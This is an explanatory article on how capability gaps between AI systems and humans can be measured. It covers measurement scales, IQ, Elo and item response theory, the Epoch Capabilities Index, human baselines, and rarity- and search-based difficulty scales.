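# Measuring the size of capability gaps between AI systems and humans

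## What does "ten times more capable than a human" mean?

A capability gap between an AI system and a person is the difference in what the two can reliably do on the same kind of task under the same conditions. People often state such gaps as multiples, such as "ten times smarter than a human" or "a thousand times more capable", usually without giving a unit. The gap could be measured in test scores, rarity in the human population, hours or dollars of human work, or computing power, and these units give different answers for the same AI system and person.

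Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has made several such claims. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported his forecast of a computer with an IQ a thousand times the average human's. By 2023 his forecast was only ten times, but compared with all of humanity (Fortune, 2023). A year later he expected the first AI smarter than humans to be ten times smarter and a successor to be 10,000 times smarter, according to *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (Robson, 2024). When an interviewer raised the 10,000 figure again in 2026, Son replied that AI would be a thousand times smarter however one defines it, according to *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*, published by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn).

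The claim that an AI is "ten times smarter" than a human has no clear meaning without a unit. If "smarter" means faster at long division, pocket calculators met that standard decades ago. If it means IQ, no score corresponds to the claim. Academic usage can be just as loose. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes the view it disputes as one in which self-improving AI quickly becomes "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human", also without a unit.

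### Intelligence, capability and power

Some of the trouble is that "smarter" can mean three different things. Capability is what a system can reliably do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Intelligence is the general ability that an observer infers from performance on many kinds of task. Power is influence over outcomes in the world, and it depends on much more than intelligence. A head of government can do things that someone far better at physics cannot, mostly because millions of people accept the authority of the office.

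In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes at length, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power. They argue that talk of "intelligence" and "superintelligence" has muddled the debate, and that once this distinction is made, very capable AI no longer implies that people lose control or that human labor becomes superfluous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from a similar premise but reach a different conclusion. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that intelligence is not a single quantity and that gains in it may not turn directly into power. But they point out that humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees, even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either.

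The chimpanzee case shows that a gap can be large and obvious even when there is no unit to measure it in. It doesn't help explain what "ten times" means, because nobody knows how many times more intelligent a human is than a chimpanzee, or what that number would measure.

The writer Kevin Kelly calls the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless because intelligence has more than one dimension. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in the Princeton CITP post *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, finds Kelly's case against superhuman AI unconvincing. Kelly's premise is sound, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. A system that beats another at every task is ahead however the tasks are weighted. Weights matter only when each system is better at some tasks, and then, as Perrier (2025) notes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, there may be no single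 ordering from less to more capable. Today's AI systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so any single number for the gap depends on how someone chose to weight the tasks.

### Which numbers allow "twice as much"

Even for one task, some measurements support more kinds of arithmetic than others. The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He classified scales by the ways their numbers can be changed without losing any information.

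The weakest scales are nominal, like the numbers on football shirts, which players could swap freely. An ordinal scale records only order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where any relabeling that keeps harder minerals above softer ones is as good as the original. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, but the zero is a convention, so one can multiply every value by a constant and add another, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or duration, has a true zero, and only its unit can be changed.

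Whether one day is "twice as hot" as another depends on the temperature scale. The ratio between a day at 20°C and a day at 10°C is 2 in Celsius, 1.36 in Fahrenheit (68 to 50 degrees), and about 1.04 in Kelvin, which starts from absolute zero. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C on all three scales, so "ten degrees Celsius warmer" describes the same difference in the weather whichever scale is used.

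Perrier applies the same types to AI. A position on a leaderboard is ordinal. A score from item response theory, a statistical method that places test-takers and questions on one scale, is at best interval. Training time, energy use and the number of parameters in a model are ratio quantities, so it makes sense to say that one model used ten times as much energy as another. Of the quantities in AI, these inputs most easily support the words "ten times", but they don't measure how capable the resulting system is.

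Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that its modern users ignore both the original criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Much of the dispute is about which statistics a researcher may compute. Stevens was fairly relaxed about this and conceded that "illegal" averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. The dispute doesn't affect the narrower point about ratios, which is that "twice" is not a finding if a harmless change of labels can turn it into "1.36 times".

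### Why no one has twice the IQ in any useful sense

IQ was originally a quotient. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old scored 200. The formula makes little sense for adults, and test makers dropped it. Modern IQ is based on rank. The test maker gives the test to a large sample, finds where a person's result falls among people of about the same age, and converts that position into a point on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD is the usual measure of spread, and on a bell curve about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average.

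An IQ of 130 means a score two standard deviations above the average, which about one person in 44 reaches. About one in six reaches 115, and about one in 740 reaches 145. The test maker chose the bell curve that sets the spacing of these scores, so the spacing isn't evidence that the steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are equal amounts of intelligence. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales, and added that psychologists don't need to define zero intelligence.

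Multiplying a score is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero, and the zero on the IQ scale is arbitrary. Test makers set the average at 100, so a computer with a thousand times the average IQ would have an IQ of 100,000, or 6,660 SDs above the average. If they had set the average at 0 instead, everyone's rank would be the same, but the computer's IQ would be 0. If the bell curve held all the way out, the top-ranked person in a world of eight billion would score about 195, and there would be nobody to rank higher scores against.

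### Orders of magnitude, odds and chess ratings

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The base-10 logarithm of a number counts its orders of magnitude, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and each equal step on a logarithmic scale multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Stevens allowed logarithms only for ratio scales, because the logarithm of a value measured from an arbitrary zero is itself arbitrary. A claim that one system is "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than another can therefore be true or false only if intelligence is measured on a ratio scale.

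Success rates can be put on a logarithmic scale by first converting them to odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% success rate is odds of 1 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1. The logarithm of the odds has no upper or lower limit, whereas a percentage must stay between 0 and 100. The logistic curve converts the logarithm of the odds back into a percentage. It is S-shaped, steep around 50% and nearly flat at both ends. Above 50%, each tenfold increase in the odds adds fewer percentage points than the one before: odds of 10 to 1 are a 91% chance, 100 to 1 are 99%, and 1,000 to 1 are 99.9%.

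In Arpad Elo's chess rating system, only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

| Rating lead | Expected share of points | Expected odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
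| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

A player with a lead of 400 Elo points is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Elo ratings have no true zero, so the ratio of two ratings is meaningless. At his record rating of 2882, Magnus Carlsen would have odds of about 4,000 to 1 against a player with half his rating, according to the formula. A player rated 1000 would have odds of only about 18 to 1 against a player rated 500.

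"Ten times better" thus has a defensible meaning in chess, but whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the rating scale. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten defined a second rating, "ExpElo", by exponentiating Elo. The two ratings make identical predictions, Elo from differences and ExpElo from ratios. Computer chess had improved in a roughly straight line for decades when plotted in Elo, but the same games plotted in ExpElo show exponential growth. Felten preferred Elo as the natural measure because chess officials had chosen it and sort human players into classes 200 points wide. This reason rests on convention, and when a reader objected that the order of the players is the only real fact, Felten allowed that this was arguably correct for chess.

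The same post shows that a game can limit how good a player can get. A player who always finds a best move cannot improve, and Felten, citing research by Ken Regan, put the rating of such a player at about 3600. The best programs of the time were rated 3400 to 3500. If that estimate was right, no opponent, however intelligent, could have been ten times better than the best program of 2018, because that would have required a rating 400 points higher.

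### What a percentage hides

Most AI results are percentages on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. These scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. A bright pupil and a professor of mathematics may both score 100% on a primary-school arithmetic test, so it would show no gap between them. On a research-level exam, the pupil and most adults would score 0%, or about 25% if they guessed on questions with four choices. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) accounts for these limits by modelling the score as an S-curve in the difference between a system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so a large difference in either direction puts the score near 0% or 100%.

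When a score is close to 100%, a small change in score can mean a large change in reliability. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors and roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, from 49:1 to 99:1. The same one-point gain from 50% to 51% improves the odds by only 4%.

A score is also only evidence about capability, as Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. Using the percentage of correct answers as the measure assumes that every question is equally informative. Without that assumption, two systems with the same percentage can receive different ability estimates, depending on which questions each got wrong.

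Suppose an insurer has two AI systems classify the same 1,100 claims. System A gets 1,000 right for $110, and System B gets 1,050 right for $1,100.

| Unit | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims right | 1,000 | 1,050 | B ahead by 5% |
| Claims wrong | 100 | 50 | B ahead by a factor of 2 |
| Cost of the run | $110 | $1,100 | A ahead by a factor of 10 |

Every row is correct, but even which system is ahead depends on the row. To choose between them, the insurer needs to know how much a mistake costs. System B makes 50 fewer mistakes for an extra $990, so it is the better buy if correcting a misclassified claim costs more than $19.80.

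If system A is replaced by a person, the comparison also has to specify which person. A trained claims adjuster and an adult picked at random would give quite different gaps. The random adult would score close to zero at translating Latin, which makes almost any competent system hundreds of times better, while a classicist might match that system. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) identifies the use of human baselines as a weak point of AI evaluation and compares the problem to thermometry, where familiar reference points such as freezing and boiling water anchor the scale. Son forecast AI at a thousand times the average human in 2017 and at ten times humanity as a whole in 2023. Nobody can tell which forecast was bolder without a named task, unit and reference group for each.

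## How are AI systems and people placed on one scale?

Two students who sat different exams can still be compared if enough other students sat both. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, does this by assigning each test-taker an ability score and each question a difficulty score. Researchers now use a version of it to rank AI models, and in 2026 one group used it to place people on the same scale.

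### Item response theory

In the simplest version, a test-taker of ability θ has the following chance of answering a question of difficulty b correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit of extra ability raises the odds to 2.7 to 1, a 73% chance, and two units raise them to 7.4 to 1, an 88% chance. A test-taker one unit below the question has a 27% chance. This is Elo's chess formula with a question in place of the opponent, and one item response theory (IRT) unit equals about 174 Elo points.

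Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so the analyst estimates both from a table of right and wrong answers, choosing the values that bring the formula's predictions closest to the table. A student who scores six out of ten on a hard paper can get a higher ability estimate than one who scores nine out of ten on an easy paper, because other students' results show which paper was harder.

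Questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones, so most versions of IRT multiply θ − b by a slope for each question. If the slope is steep, the chance of success rises from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ability, while if it is shallow, strong test-takers do only slightly better than weak ones.

### From questions to benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the research institute Epoch AI, treats a whole benchmark as a single question. The formula becomes

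expected score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic curve. Epoch AI applies the same formula to regularly updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, 4.6 × 0.21 is 0.97, which means odds of 2.6 to 1 and an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, the product is 0.37 and the expected score is 59%. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

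The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose model A took only an easy benchmark, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | – |
| B | 88% | 27% |
| C | – | 50% |

B is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is three units harder. A is one unit above the easy benchmark, and C is level with the hard one. C is therefore two units more capable than A. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 12% for A on the hard benchmark and about 95% for C on the easy one.

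With real data the slopes are unknown and the scores are noisy, so one connecting model isn't enough. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, where most models score near zero, and the researchers think the difficulty of these benchmarks is probably overestimated.

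### The zero and the unit are free choices

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Doubling them all and halving the slopes doesn't either. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to choose its zero and its unit.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, or 1.46 times as much. The ECI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a ratio of 1.15. Both ratios depend on how the scale was set, so neither measures how many times more capable GPT-5 is. Differences between scores are more meaningful, and Epoch AI says a ten-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

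In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record ECI of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Fable 5.2 scored 24 points above GPT-5, a slightly larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These scores are uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A model's score can also change after release, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results shift existing scores. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 166 in an earlier analysis.

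Even a difference in ECI doesn't translate into a single figure for how many times better one system is than another. A 20-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about 5 on WeirdML and by more than 60 on ARC-AGI, because the two benchmarks have different slopes. This differs from chess, where a given Elo lead means the same odds against every opponent. However, when the ECI launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete.

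### What an average score hides

Two models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, even though Astra was ahead overall.

A percentage on a single benchmark also doesn't show whether a model fails the same questions every time or a different few on each run. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in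 a family correctly on four attempts each, which takes 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set the ECI record, came ninth. GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by less than 7 points on a single try and by 29 points when every answer had to be right.

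GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% success rate and gave 16 right answers in a row 92.4% of the time. If its errors fell at random, it would have done so only 70% of the time. The rate was higher because the model nearly always failed the same few questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Consistent failures are easier to manage, since a user can learn which jobs not to give the model.

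The exam doesn't establish that people are more reliable than AI at simple tasks. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, although Kelly and colleagues had kept only questions that at least three of four people solved. They also measured people on single attempts. If mistakes were random, a person with a 90.8% success rate would get 16 answers right in a row only about a fifth of the time.

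### Adding people to the scale

In March 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, entered groups of people into the Rosetta Stone data as if each group were an AI model. It took their scores from published studies. The "average human" scores came mostly from crowd workers and other non-specialists. The "skilled generalists" included people who had or were working towards PhDs in other subjects, and the "domain experts" were mostly specialists in the subject of the test.

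| Group | Estimated capability | AI models nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Level with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Just above GPT-5 (2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

On this scale, which covers only technical and scientific benchmarks, AI passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The gap between the average human and the expert is 1.99 units, and so is the gap between the expert and the top performer. This match means little because the top-performer tier rests on two scores of 90%, one by a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad on a mathematics benchmark and the other by the best player on the visual benchmark GeoBench.

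Other human baselines also rest on little data. The skilled generalist's 40% in mathematics came from one computer science PhD student, and a perfect average-human score on a visual puzzle test came from three volunteers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one sample of experts scored 81% and another scored 70%. An AI that scored 75% would be above or below "expert level" depending on the sample used. The studies also differ in time limits, payment and access to tools.

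Wei and colleagues (2025) concluded that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. An audit in *HumanVQA* (2026) found that 52 of 101 reports on visual benchmarks had no human baseline. Only one of the other 49 stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

When the lab published its tiers, a commenter objected that AI couldn't have passed average humans and experts, since both still have jobs. The lab replied that its tiers describe accuracy on closed-ended test questions, and that matching an expert on those questions doesn't mean replacing one at work. Epoch AI's experience supports the distinction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the institute's daily work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard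 the institute expects of employees.

### Can one axis rank both people and models?

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to leave out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense and simple visual reasoning, to get its tiers into a sensible order. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, while the average humans had mostly taken common-sense tests. Common-sense tests are easy for people but were hard for AI, so the formula produced high scores for the average humans.

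Missing data caused part of the problem. When the lab guessed plausible scores for tests a group had never taken, most expert groups moved back above the average human. But the average human still ranked too high, and more data may not fix this completely. Under the Rosetta Stone formula, whoever has the higher capability must have the higher expected score on every benchmark. An average person who beats a model at visual puzzles but loses to it at graduate chemistry would have to rank both above and below the model.

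*Humanity's First Exam* gives direct evidence that different things are hard for people and models. People did best on image questions (84%) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%), while the models scored 83% and 98% on those same categories. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for the models. The exact figure calls for some caution because the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail.

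The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a single axis works tolerably well for comparing humans with each other, or language models with each other, because human brains resemble one another and so do language models. However, the axis for humans and the axis for language models match poorly. The essay gives the example of a bat scientist who finds human vision astonishing and human sonar atrocious. Calling AI abilities "uneven" similarly takes the human profile of abilities as the standard.

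The essay also disputes the spacing of the scale. The logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% count as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% count as two. Other curves can fit the data about as well, and if each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the order of the models. The spacing affects claims about the speed of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The essay tentatively attributes part of this speedup to newer benchmarks, which have steeper slopes and concentrate on the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning that newer models are good at, but it calls the evidence far from conclusive.

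Epoch AI's best defense of a single scale is that it works surprisingly well for comparing AI models with one another. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the model rankings had a median correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. In its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second, much weaker factor mainly separated Anthropic's Claude models from their competitors. The Claude models were relatively good at operating software and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

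Developers may be working on everything at once, making unrelated skills rise together, so a common factor doesn't prove that models have one underlying ability. The reason hardly matters for ranking models. But the correlations come only from data on AI models, so they don't justify putting people on the same scale.

### Four axes instead of one

In September 2026 the lab replaced its single axis with four. Each test-taker, human or AI, now has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights that determine how much each ability counts. The expected score is

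g + (1 − g) · σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)

where the θs are the abilities, the ws are the weights, d is the difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. If a benchmark gives equal weight to two skills, a test-taker with abilities of 2 and 0 has the same expected score as one with 1 and 1.

The data covered nine human groups and many AI models but included only 6% of the possible scores, about six per test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and weights explained these scores equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes. The lab added two assumptions to get a single set. The first was a strict ordering of some human groups, in which a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee is at least as good as one of its members. The second was a weaker assumption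 that each new model in a family improves on the one before.

The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
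| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average humans, below experts |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, for lack of recent scores |

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores far better than a single axis did. On the science axis, every model since 2023 was above the human groups, including models that clearly could not do a working scientist's job. On a chemistry test about hazardous knowledge, for example, specialists with PhDs scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The lab attributes this lead to the tests, which it says reward broad recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research.

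The positions of the human groups are also less certain than they appear in the table. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs fit the data equally well but placed people differently. In those four, AI was close to passing every human group on agentic tasks, and the best models were still below the average human on abstract puzzles. The data also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The human positions on agentic tasks depend on only a few measurements, so having more people take the tests would be the quickest way to settle the disagreement.

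## Is there a capability scale with a real zero and a fixed unit?

Saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is not one. Researchers have tried to build a ratio scale by measuring either how few people can solve a problem or how long a computer might have to search for the solution. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked on both approaches.

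### Rating questions by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated test questions by what they demand of whoever answers them. Their method, ADeLe, covers 18 kinds of demand. Eleven concern mental abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and its "volume", which reflects how long a competent person would need to read and answer it.

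Each kind of demand has a written rubric with levels from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and three sample questions per level. In the Sally–Anne test, for instance, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of 900 ratings, GPT-4o's levels had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that five of the paper's authors agreed on. A model's ability on a demand is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower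 the 62% but not change the 4.3. A model's ability also depends only on its own answers, unlike its ECI score.

The ratings predict results fairly well. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, a predictor using only the ratings could tell which was which 84% of the time on average, and 75% of the time on benchmarks left out of its training. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the work also helps explain a long dispute over whether AI can reason, because the two sides had relied on tests that demand very different levels of reasoning.

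Zhou and colleagues designed the levels as a ratio scale, on which level 6 would be twice as demanding as level 3. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to solve a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. They based this rule partly on education statistics, which bear on the knowledge scales, and then extended it to all the other scales. GPT-4o rated the questions only in whole numbers, which show their order but don't establish that the steps between levels are equal.

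The researchers suggest that doubling a question's level should halve the logarithm of the odds of success, but the curves they fit don't have this property. For a model with an ability of 4 and a curve with a slope of 1, the log odds are 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4. If each doubling halved the log odds, they would never reach 0, and the model would have a better than even chance at every level.

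### Using the world's population as the yardstick

Peter Romero and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, they define the level of a question as

level = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and the base B is the factor by which that share falls at each level. If one person in 1,000 can solve a question, it is level 3 with base 10 and about level 4.3 with base 5.

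As a measure of rarity, this is a ratio scale. Level 0 means that everyone succeeds, and changing the base multiplies every level by the same factor, like converting metres to feet. Doubling the level squares the share of people who succeed. With base 10, one person in 100 solves a level 2 question and one in 10,000 solves a level 4 question. ADeLe's rule of thumb puts the same two questions at levels 3 and 5. This one-level shift in the zero changes the ratio between them from 2 to about 1.7.

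Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers had to estimate p. They started with results from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils aged about 9 to 14
- ICAR, a free alternative to commercial IQ tests
- a two-minute reasoning test that 168,415 British adults took for the UK Biobank health study
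- ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions tried by 189 residents of the United States and Britain

They then asked language models to extrapolate from these groups to everyone. In PISA, for example, 19% of students solved a problem about a man's walking speed. They gave the model the problem, the 19% figure and a description of the students, and asked it what share of all people would solve the problem in 2025, allowing for age, health, schooling and forgetting.

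To check the models' judgement, the researchers gave them the results of a subgroup, such as younger people or one country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the five models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for using the subgroup's result unchanged. On TIMSS, the models were off by 12 to 16 points and the unchanged result by 13, so most of the models did not improve on it. The correlation between the models' predictions and the actual results was 0.59 for a group of mostly Western and English-speaking countries, but 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

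Even an error of 3 percentage points matters a great deal for rare skills. Estimating 53% when the true share is 50% barely changes a question's level, but estimating 3.1% when the true share is 0.1% lowers it from 3 to 1.5. The smaller samples can't correct such an error, since a group of 189 people would probably include nobody who could solve a one-in-1,000 question. On multiple-choice tests with four options, there is also the problem that a quarter of people would guess correctly, so no question could get above level 0.6.

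### One level is a different distance in each skill

Romero and colleagues also used their estimates to check ADeLe's assumption that success becomes ten times rarer with each level. For each skill, they took the questions that demanded that skill more than any other, averaged the estimated rarity at each ADeLe level and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the base, which is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level.

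| Skill | Fitted base | How much rarer success becomes from level 1 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 33,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | 5,100 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 130 times |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 5 times |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 4 times |

A model that gains two levels in volume can therefore handle questions that about 1,000 times fewer people can solve, while the same gain in comprehension corresponds to only 2.6 times fewer people. A model with an ability of 4 in every skill would look balanced on a chart but be much further ahead of most people in some skills than in others.

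Converting every level into rarity would correct for this if the bases were accurate, but they are rough because each line is fitted to at most five averages. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation in those averages for learning new concepts, 43% for comprehension and 12% for unusualness. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, as if people found the more demanding questions easier, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of questions at the higher levels. The lines also start at different heights. At level 0, the estimated rarity is about 14 times higher for spatial reasoning than for knowledge, so "no demand" doesn't mark a common zero.

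An ability can be rare without being difficult. About one person in 20,000 speaks Icelandic, so an everyday question in Icelandic would be above level 4 with base 10, although a five-year-old in Reykjavik could answer it. The population also includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues point out that this may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a comparison with healthy, educated adults would.

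The scale also can't measure how far an AI is ahead of every human, though it can show that the AI does things few people can do. With base 10, a problem that only one living person can solve is at level 9.9. A problem that nobody can solve has no level, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Counting the search for an answer

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, measures difficulty without counting people. The measure comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Suppose a computer has to find a program that produces the right answer, and it works through possible programs, giving shorter ones more of its time. There are 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits, so if the right program is ℓ bits long and takes τ steps to run, the search takes up to about 2^ℓ × τ steps. Levin's measure, Kt, is the base-2 logarithm of this number for the program that makes it smallest:

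Kt = ℓ + log₂ τ

A 10-bit program is one of 1,024 candidates. If it takes 8 steps to run, the search takes up to about 8,192 steps, so the problem has a Kt of 13 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of search steps, so ten extra bits multiply it by about 1,000.

In C-test ONE, which Hernández-Orallo built on this idea, AI models have to continue a sequence. The "programs" are hints in plain English, and a language model runs them. A hint's length in bits depends on the probability that the language model assigns to its wording, given the start of the sequence. A hint with a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits long, and strange phrases count as longer than common ones. The running time is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model generates before it finishes the answer.

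### How a weak examiner can set a hard test

Some problems are easier to create than to solve. Anyone can invent a complicated rule and write out the sequence it produces, but working out the rule from the sequence may be extremely hard. The examiner starts with the rule, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem it sets.

In C-test ONE, Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, writes the rules that generate the sequences. The system runs each rule several times to check that it produces the same sequence. It then looks for rival rules that fit the opening terms but continue differently. If a rival is about as simple as the original, the question is unfair, and the system shows more terms until the rival no longer fits. Finally, a small open model, Qwen3-14B, has to continue the sequence given a hint, which can be the complete rule. The smallest hint that works sets the difficulty.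 Gemini wrote 151 sequences, of which 107 passed the first check, 71 the second and 51 the third.

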